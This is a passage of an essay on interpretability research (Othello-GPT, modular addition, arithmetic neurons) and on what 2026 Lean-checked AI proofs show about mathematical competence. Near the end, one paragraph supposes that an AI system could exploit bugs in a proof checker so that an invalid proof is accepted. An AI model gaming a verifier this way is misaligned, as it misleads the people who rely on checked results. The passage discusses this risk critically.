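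Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, explained why linear probes had failed. The network records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move, not whether it is black or white. A probe for colour has to combine this record with whose turn it is, which a weighted sum can't do. With the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty", a linear probe was right up to 99.6% of the time. The researchers could flip a disc in the network's record just by adding a suitable list of numbers to the activations at each layer, after which the network averaged 0.10 errors.

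The network seems to use the board and shortcuts together. In the second half of a game, it often got the legal moves right at an earlier layer than the board. More of the empty squares are legal by then, so a simpler shortcut may be enough. But edits to the board still worked on late positions, with 0.11 errors on average.

### Neurons that detect legal moves

A move in Othello is legal if a line of opposing discs runs from the chosen square to one of the player's own discs. The board has 1,036 such patterns, 15 to 18 for each square. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, a 2024 post on LessWrong, reports that many single neurons in the later layers respond to a few patterns that make the same move legal. In three of those layers, such neurons detected three quarters of the patterns with almost no misses or false alarms.

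The rules that the network uses to work out the board are rougher. When a player has just moved to A4 and there are discs on B4 and C4, one rule pushes the record of B4, C4 and D4 towards one owner. This is sometimes wrong, and later layers then have to correct the record. The best guess in the post is that Othello-GPT has many independent rules of this kind rather than a single concise algorithm.

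Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) automated the search in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*. For each neuron, they fitted a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions about the board that predicts how active the neuron will be. In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation in activity for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. The network still predicted legal moves well when the researchers replaced such neurons with their trees, but did much worse when they removed the neurons.

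They also ran a more precise, well-controlled test. For each square, they chose two patterns that could make it legal, switched off the neurons for one of them, and looked at positions that contained only one of the two. The square's probability fell by an average of 5.7 percentage points when the targeted pattern made it legal, and by 3.1 points when the other pattern did. In the paper's summary, they describe the effect as 5 to 10 times as strong, but that is true only on the strictest measures and for squares away from the centre. In 99.4% of the targeted positions, every legal move still ranked above every illegal one. The network must have other ways of finding the same moves, as Singh and colleagues acknowledge.

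### Altered rules and illegal moves

In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained networks on mixtures of ordinary Othello and a variant. One variant flips only the two outermost discs in a captured line. Another removes captured discs and allows any move next to one of the player's own discs. A third keeps the ordinary rules but scrambles the symbols that stand for the squares.

The networks represented the board in largely the same way in both games. Edits made with a probe from ordinary Othello changed the moves in the variants nearly as well as edits made with the variants' own probes. With scrambled symbols, the two sets of probes looked unrelated before rotation, with a similarity of 0.03 on a scale where 1 means identical. The best possible rotation raised the similarity to 0.98, but it also raised the similarity of random control probes to 0.68.

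The same moves can lead to different boards under different rules, so a network that plays two games has to track which one it is playing. Chawla and colleagues found a mechanism for this in the middle layers. When they altered its activity, the network applied the other game's rules to openings that both games allow, but when they made a matched control edit, it did not. These results are good evidence that the network's record of the board doesn't depend on particular symbols and is partly separate from the rules for changing it.

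Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, studied three kinds of illegal Othello move: moving to an occupied square, moving to an empty square without capturing anything, and making a move legal only for the opponent. The total probability that Othello-GPT assigned to illegal moves stayed low but rose to 7.1% by move 58. Linear probes could distinguish legal moves from illegal ones and separate the three kinds of illegal move.

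Cao and colleagues also built a detector that needs no labelled examples of illegal moves. It measures how much the activations change from one turn to the next, and gives a move a high score when these changes become unusually small after it. A random illegal move scored higher than a random legal one about 68% of the time, where chance is 50%. The figure rose to about 75% when they first passed the activations through a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents them with a small number of active features.

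The detector may be responding to surprise rather than illegality. In games of random legal moves, every legal move is equally likely, so illegal moves are the only surprising ones. A fairer test would use a network trained on expert games, where a legal blunder is surprising too. Cao and colleagues also leave for future work whether editing these activations would make the network play illegal moves.

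### A chess board that may go unused

Balogh and Jelasity came to a less favourable conclusion about chess. They trained linear probes to read the board from the last layer of each of their 24 networks, then had an opponent choose the legal moves that made the probe's board most inaccurate. If a network relied on that board, this opponent should have provoked many illegal moves. Against the network trained to predict the next symbol in 10 million random games, it provoked an illegal move in 54% of games, compared with 67% for an opponent that moved at random.

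Errors in the decoded board rarely explained the illegal moves that this opponent provoked. Only 14% of the network's illegal moves would have been legal on the decoded board. The share was 19% for the similar network trained on 16 million human games, but over 50% for one trained on 500,000 games. Balogh and Jelasity also calculated how the last layer's activations would have to change to improve the probe's output, and how they would have to change to improve the predicted move. The two directions were almost at right angles in every network. They conclude that the decoded board plays no causal role in most of the networks.

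This evidence weakens the explanation that a network makes illegal moves because it has lost track of the pieces. In most of these errors, the network still contained enough information to show that the move was illegal. But the conclusion about causes goes too far, because a network has nearly finished choosing its move by the last layer. It could have used the board earlier and still kept a copy. The Othello experiments also edited the middle layers, while Balogh and Jelasity did not edit any activations. Making the same edits to their chess networks would be a much better test.

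### Adding on a dial

Researchers understand a few very small networks almost completely. One is the one-layer transformer in Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. It adds numbers modulo 113, which means that counting starts again from 0 after 112, so 68 + 57 gives 12 (125 − 113). After training on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums, it got nearly all the others right.

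It treats each number as a position on a dial. On one of its dials, each step of 1 turns the hand by 14/113 of a circle, or about 44.6°. The number 68 then lies at 152.9° and 57 at 22.3°. Adding the angles gives 175.2°, which is exactly where 12 lies. The network stores the sine and cosine of each angle and combines them with the identity

$$\cos(x+y) = \cos x \cos y - \sin x \sin y$$

and the matching one for sines.

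One dial isn't enough, because other numbers lie close to 12 on it. The network uses five, whose hands turn by 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 parts in 113 for each step. For every possible answer $c$ to $a+b$, it adds up how well the dials agree:

$$\text{score}(c) = \sum_{k} \cos\left(\frac{2\pi k}{113}(a+b-c)\right), \quad k \in \{14, 35, 41, 42, 52\}.$$

The table works this out for 68 + 57, with equal weight on each dial. (The network weights them somewhat differently.)

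| Dial ($k$) | Answer 12 | Answer 13 | Answer 28 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.99 |
| 35 | 1 | −0.37 | 0.96 |
| 41 | 1 | −0.65 | 0.34 |
| 42 | 1 | −0.69 | 0.94 |
| 52 | 1 | −0.97 | −0.65 |
| Total | 5 | −2.0 | 2.6 |

All the dials agree only on the right answer. The closest competitors are 28 and 109, with about half its score.

Nanda and colleagues tested this account by altering the network's output. Removing any of the five dials made its predictions worse, while removing everything else made them better. The mechanism was also visible inside the network before it showed in the answers. The dials formed between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the data, while performance on new sums was still poor. Performance improved suddenly only afterwards, as training removed the memorized answers that had been interfering.

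Investigators can miss a mechanism like this if they look for it in the wrong terms. Networks that multiply modulo a prime seemed to use a disorderly mixture of frequencies until *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) showed that the networks turn multiplication into addition. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so adding the exponents gives their product, 3⁵, which is 5. When the numbers were ordered by these exponents, the network's structure looked simple. The first linear probes of Othello-GPT similarly failed because they looked for disc colours. Failing to find a rule is therefore weak evidence that a network lacks it.

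Networks trained on the same task don't always learn the same mechanism. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that changes in training settings had led networks to learn different circuits for modular addition, but argues that these circuits all implement one abstract algorithm.

### How language models add

Large language models seem to do arithmetic less neatly. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied four models, including Llama3-8B and GPT-J, on short problems such as "226 − 68 =". They replaced parts of a model's activity with activity from a different problem and measured how much the answer changed. In Llama3-8B, about 200 neurons in each of the 16 later layers accounted for most of the model's performance on each operation.

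These neurons follow partial rules. One responds to subtractions with results between 150 and 180 and raises the scores of all the answers in that range. Others respond to properties such as an even first number. Each rule leaves many answers open, but more of the neurons raise the score of 158 than of any competing answer. Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of the important neurons to rules of this kind, though they required only a 60% overlap between a neuron's behaviour and the rule.

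They then switched off all the neurons for one rule at a time. Accuracy fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on problems to which the rule applied, and it fell less on other problems. The comparison with other problems matters because removing neurons at random could also cause errors. When the model gave wrong answers, the relevant neurons gave slightly less total support to the right answer, though there were no fewer of them.

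*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) gives a different account of some of the same models. It proposes that GPT-J represents numbers on a helix, which combines circles with a straight line for size, and that it builds the helix for $a+b$ from those for $a$ and $b$. The two accounts may describe the same process at different scales. A neuron that responds to a range of results could depend on position along the line, and one that responds to even numbers could depend on position around a circle. Nikankin and colleagues accept that models use periodic features but think these are only part of the mechanism.

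Periodic patterns are also easy to overinterpret. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found in *Convergent Evolution* that every language model they examined had patterns that repeat every 2, 5 and 10 numbers. The same patterns appear in a simple count of how often each number occurs in text, so a network can pick them up without learning any arithmetic.

Fu and colleagues trained a transformer and an LSTM on the same text and used linear probes to read each number's last digit from its embedding. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, the transformer scored 85 and the LSTM scored about 0, although the repeating pattern in the LSTM's embeddings was stronger. This is possible because the average embedding of numbers ending in 3 can differ clearly from that of numbers ending in 4 even when the individual embeddings overlap too much to separate. When the researchers replaced every number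 in the training text with a random one, drawn according to how often each number appeared, the pattern survived but the probe's score fell to chance.

They criticize the work on modular addition, among other studies, for relying too much on such patterns. This is unfair, because that work also showed, by removing the dials, that the network needed them.

### One mechanism or many?

Suppose Othello-GPT's neurons detected all 1,036 patterns perfectly. People disagree about whether the network would then have the rule for legal moves or only a collection of smaller rules.

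Separate neurons don't meet Davies's requirement of a single component behind all the cases, because a gap in training could leave one square with the wrong rule and the others unaffected. Nikankin and colleagues think that separate rules might be enough for a board game but that no such rule is likely to work for every possible sum. A neuron for results between 150 and 180 contributes nothing to a sum in the billions. (They add that models which read numbers one digit at a time might work differently.)

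A reader commenting on *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* defends the opposite view, suggesting that a set of local rules amounts to an algorithm if a short description generates all of them, as the capture rule does for the 1,036 patterns. A circuit for addition can consist entirely of simple local operations that run in parallel, and no single part of it looks like an algorithm. A transformer also works in parallel, so it has to test every square separately however well it has learned the rule. Another reader points out that eight layers can't replay a game of 60 moves in order, so this network may not be able to use a tidier method.

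The suggested criterion is too broad, because a short rule also generates our standard example of memorization, the table that lists the verdict for every binary string of up to 20 symbols. Unlike that table, which has one entry per string, the 1,036 patterns cover an enormous number of positions. In a finite game, a complete set of exact patterns seems close enough to the rule to count, since it is the rule written out square by square. The case for counting Othello-GPT's rougher rules for updating the board is weaker, because they are right only when other rules correct them.

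A fixed list of number ranges can't cover addition of numbers of any length, so some step has to repeat. A single mechanism doesn't guarantee full coverage either. The five dials form one procedure, but the network has no symbol for any number above 112.

A full account of a network's mechanism could in principle rule out hidden exceptions that a finite test can miss, as the proofs in Lan's thesis do for some very small networks. Explanations of larger networks are too incomplete to do this. More than half of the neurons in Othello-GPT's layer 5 don't fit a short rule well, and an exception could depend on any of them.

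## What do machine proofs show about mathematical competence?

Researchers can't yet trace how the largest models reach their answers, so most of the evidence about what those models know comes from their outputs. In 2026 these included proofs of some of the most famous conjectures in mathematics, and computer programs checked every step.

### How Lean checks a proof

Lean is a programming language in which people and models can write proofs precisely enough for a computer to check. Here is a complete theorem with its proof:

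```
theorem step (P Q : Prop) (h : P → Q) (p : P) : Q := h p
```

The brackets list the assumptions: two propositions P and Q, a proof *h* that P implies Q, and a proof *p* of P. The claim, Q, follows the brackets, and its proof is "h p". Lean treats a proof that P implies Q as a function that turns any proof of P into a proof of Q, so it accepts "h p" as a proof of Q. It would reject "h q", where *q* is a proof of Q, because *h* only works on proofs of P. Carroll's Tortoise accepted both premises but still didn't draw the conclusion. Lean can draw it because it applies the rule as an operation and doesn't need it as another premise.

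A checker makes a model's errors much less important. Suppose a model finds a valid proof in one attempt out of 1,000, and its attempts are independent. It then has about a 95% chance of finding at least one valid proof in 3,000 attempts. The checker discards the failures, so the model and checker together output only valid proofs. The Brief's *AI finally solves some math problems mathematicians couldn't* (2026) summarizes a paper by George Tsoukalas and colleagues about a system of this kind, in which a language model proposed arguments and Lean checked them. The system solved nine open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős.

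### Three proofs from late 2026

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns the zeta function, whose zeros are closely tied to how the prime numbers are spread out. Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, states that for every complex number $s$,

$$\zeta(s) = 0,\quad s \notin \{-2, -4, -6, \dots\},\quad s \neq 1 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \operatorname{Re}(s) = \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

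(The zeta function has no value at 1, but functions in Lean need a value everywhere, so the statement leaves that point out.)

Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked on the proof with the company's model Claude for about six weeks. By his account, quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Did Claude Just Solve Math’s Most Famous Problem?* (2026), he steered Claude towards the right setting, and Claude supplied the decisive step, a very long chain of "theta lifts", a known way of turning one kind of highly symmetric function into another. On November 20 he released the result as 17 million lines of Lean, without a paper.

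The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities certified that the proof is correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of people had compiled the code, and several independently written checkers had accepted it. In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Sutherland (2026) reports from his own checks that all 175,187 files compiled without errors and that the main theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms. The axiom check matters because Lean lets an unfinished proof compile if it uses the placeholder "sorry", which would have appeared as an extra axiom.

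OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, which Christopher Sogge proposed in 1991. The conjecture limits how long waves can stay sharply focused. It implies the Kakeya conjecture, about how little room it takes to turn a needle, and Stein's restriction conjecture. Mathematicians had proved local smoothing in two dimensions and Kakeya in three, and the new proof covers every dimension. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题* (2026), which paraphrases OpenAI's statement, the key to the proof was a newly constructed differential equation. OpenAI had the proof on October 18 and a Lean version the next day, and later published both.

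On November 23, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs that VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture of Leslie Valiant's from 1979. For a 2 × 2 matrix with rows $a, b$ and $c, d$, the determinant is $ad - bc$ and the permanent is $ad + bc$. Determinants of large matrices are easy to compute. Valiant conjectured that permanents are not, in the sense that the number of additions and multiplications they require grows faster than any fixed power of the matrix's size $n$. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports that Anthropic's proof gives a lower bound of the form

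$$e^{c(\ln n)^{4/3}} = n^{\,c(\ln n)^{1/3}}$$

for some constant $c > 0$. The power of $n$ on the right keeps growing, so the bound eventually exceeds every fixed power. OpenAI's bound has 5/4 in place of 4/3, and the methods look similar. Both proofs come with Lean versions. NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* reports that an internal Claude model found Anthropic's proof, that a second checker, nanoda, also went through it, and that the company published it before any mathematician had checked it.

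These proofs are the strongest evidence so far of what AI systems can do in a formal domain, because a model can't have memorized a proof that nobody had found. By contrast, the models that Shelat and colleagues tested on automata might have memorized solutions to the published problems. A model can still use ideas from earlier work in a new proof, as human mathematicians do. The European Mathematical Society (2026) pointed out that OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow, followed a strategy close to one that three mathematicians had suggested.

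There are also too many results to attribute to luck. *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) cites a count that OpenAI's October 6 release alone covered 90 of the top 500 open problems in mathematics. The three results described above are all proofs of general statements. Searching through examples until something works can produce a counterexample, but it could not have established these results.

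### Is it the model or the whole system?

Lean has explicit rules of proof, so a model that works with it doesn't need to follow them reliably. Replacing Lean with another correct checker would change very little. If we replaced Claude with a program that typed random characters, the system would still never output an invalid proof, but it wouldn't output any interesting proofs.

A program could try every possible text in order of length and use a checker to test each one. It would eventually find a proof of every provable theorem, so in principle it would have both soundness and full breadth. But there are about $10^{170}$ texts of 100 characters on a keyboard with 50 symbols, and any proof of the Riemann hypothesis would probably be far longer. The model helps find proofs in a feasible amount of time by choosing promising steps from among the valid ones.

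Checked proofs are excellent evidence that a model can find proofs, but much weaker evidence that it reliably follows the rules on its own. Files in the Riemann library average about 99 lines, and Lean can check each one once it has checked the files it depends on, so an error in one place can be repaired without starting again. The finished library doesn't show how many errors there were along the way.

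The human's contribution is harder to measure. *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (Anthropic, August 2026) reported that an unreleased Claude had attempted the Riemann hypothesis and failed, though it made progress on a related problem. Three months later, Claude succeeded with Alpöge steering. His guidance may have made the difference, but the model may also have improved in the meantime. Human steering mattered less for the hundreds of results OpenAI released on October 6. According to thezvi, a single model produced most of them from a single prompt.

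Mathematicians also disagree about whom to credit. Anthropic named a Claude model as the author of its VP ≠ VNP paper. OpenAI signed the Navier–Stokes paper as a company, while acknowledging that mathematicians and models had worked together. Credit partly depends on who deserves recognition and who takes responsibility for mistakes, so these decisions don't settle which system has the competence. It seems best to attribute competence to the system that would succeed again under the same conditions. Sometimes this is a model with a checker. For the Riemann hypothesis, we only know that a model, a checker and an expert succeeded together.

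### What a checked proof leaves open

A checker establishes that a proof supports its formal statement, but someone still has to confirm that the statement means what was intended. In *MENTA v6*, González (2025), a newcomer to Lean's discussion forum, announced a formal equivalence with the Riemann hypothesis, "verified without sorry". A reader found a comment in the code that marked the zeta function as a stub, a stand-in for the real definition.

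The 2026 proof doesn't have this problem. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described a formal statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib more than a year earlier. Sutherland confirmed that the proof used the official copy of Mathlib, and two programs compared Alpöge's theorem with a separate file containing only Mathlib's statement.

The formal proof can also differ from the explanation that accompanies it. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Anders Hansen's team at Cambridge studied the Navier–Stokes proof and found that the Lean code didn't match the written paper. Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, and OpenAI thinks its models may have found two different proofs. If so, readers of the paper would not learn the argument that Lean checked.

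The checker could have a bug. Lean relies on a small program, the kernel, to check all proofs. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recalls that people found a spate of bugs in Lean's kernel and other checkers in 2026, when AI models became very good at looking for them. A system that makes enough attempts might stumble on an invalid proof that a faulty checker accepts, much as a determined opponent finds errors in chess networks that ordinary games don't reveal. Breitner hasn't seen an AI agent exploit such a bug unless someone asked it to. He also built con-leche, one of the checkers that accepted the Riemann proof. It comes with a proof that it can't accept a false theorem, provided standard set theory is sound.

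Even perfect proof checking doesn't measure how reliable a model is on similar or easier problems. OpenAI's model tried about 4,000 open problems in October and produced 722 manuscripts, so it failed on more than 80% of the problems even if each manuscript solved a different one. The result is still remarkable for problems that people had failed to solve, but a list of successes alone wouldn't have shown the failure rate. The Week's *Mathspocalypse now* (2026) cites The Economist's finding that only 127 of the manuscripts came with code for a proof checker. According to thezvi, OpenAI soon withdrew three manuscripts, all without Lean proofs. We can't infer much from that difference, because at the same rate we would expect fewer than one withdrawal among the 127. We should trust the checked proofs more because of how Lean works.

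A better test of reliability could use VP ≠ VNP. Aaronson notes that the proofs exclude number systems in which 1 + 1 = 0. In those systems, adding and subtracting are the same, so the permanent equals the determinant and is easy to compute. An evaluator could ask a model whether permanents are hard to compute in such a system, and at which step the proof would fail. Anyone who understood the proof should be able to answer both questions, but a model could write a valid proof and still get them wrong. After all, GPT-5 explained an error in one proof and missed the same error in another.

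### Solving and understanding

The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, which thousands of mathematicians have signed, describes proofs as valuable because they make their conclusions as certain as possible and because they impart understanding. For most of history, a person who proved a major theorem almost always understood the proof, so solving a famous problem was a good sign of understanding.

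*Slopocalypse*, a critical blog post about OpenAI's October release, argues that mathematicians earn credit for solving problems even though this is only a proxy for what matters, new understanding. Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* draws on interviews with more than 20 mathematicians. Even those who thought AI might eventually surpass people at every mathematical task denied that mathematics would then be "solved", because solving open problems is only one of its goals. Asking authors to explain a proof on video could help show whether they understand it.

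Alpöge might have found such a video hard to make. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes him admitting that he presented the argument "before having mastered a massive neighbourhood around its mathematics". The proof has since become more accessible. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* reports that others have cut it to 300,000 lines, and with extreme compression to 76,000, less than half a percent of the original. Fields medallists are starting to understand it.

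Models can help mathematicians simplify machine proofs. OpenAI's October release included a proof that Landau–Siegel zeros, certain hypothetical exceptions to the usual behaviour of prime numbers, don't exist. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* describes how mathematicians simplified it. Ben Green of Oxford found an elegant version through conversations with OpenAI's Astra model, and an undergraduate, Kevin Barreto, shortened the proof to three pages. Bryce Kerr, who produced another version, asks an AI for the main ideas, fills in the details himself, and asks again when he gets stuck.

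This is good evidence that models can explain proofs well enough to be useful, because the mathematicians end up with arguments they can check themselves. It is weaker evidence that the system that found a proof understands it, because a different model may have explained the proof, and an expert can often repair a vague explanation.

Asking for an explanation is also a better test of people than of models. A person who can explain a proof clearly can usually answer questions about it and adapt it. The models that Mancoridis and colleagues tested often defined a concept correctly but misapplied it, so we should follow a model's fluent explanation with questions such as the one about permanents. We also shouldn't hold models to a higher standard than people. Mathematicians routinely rely on theorems whose proofs they have never read, and we still say they know mathematics.

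### Famous theorems and long sums

After training on ordinary text, Barman and colleagues' 0.6-billion-weight model got every one of its 21- and 22-digit sums wrong when it had to write the answer without tools. This is evidence about what a small network learns from examples of sums, and it doesn't suggest that a much larger system can't find proofs. Claude, which proved the Riemann hypothesis, is one of the most capable models in existence and had Lean to catch its mistakes.

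The failures on addition still matter, despite the proofs. A system can discard any number of failed attempts before it finds a proof, but to add reliably it has to be right every time, on numbers of any length. It could therefore be extraordinarily good at proving theorems and still make mistakes in long sums when it works unaided, as many mathematicians do. A network that fails on numbers just longer than those in its training data shows that good performance on familiar cases can come from something other than the general rule, which is a reason to test larger models too.

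A network that passes every addition test it is given may still fail on a longer sum. A model with access to Lean could get around this limitation by writing a program for addition and proving that it gives the right answer for every pair of numbers. This should be easy for current models, and the proof would cover sums far too long for the model to work out reliably by itself.
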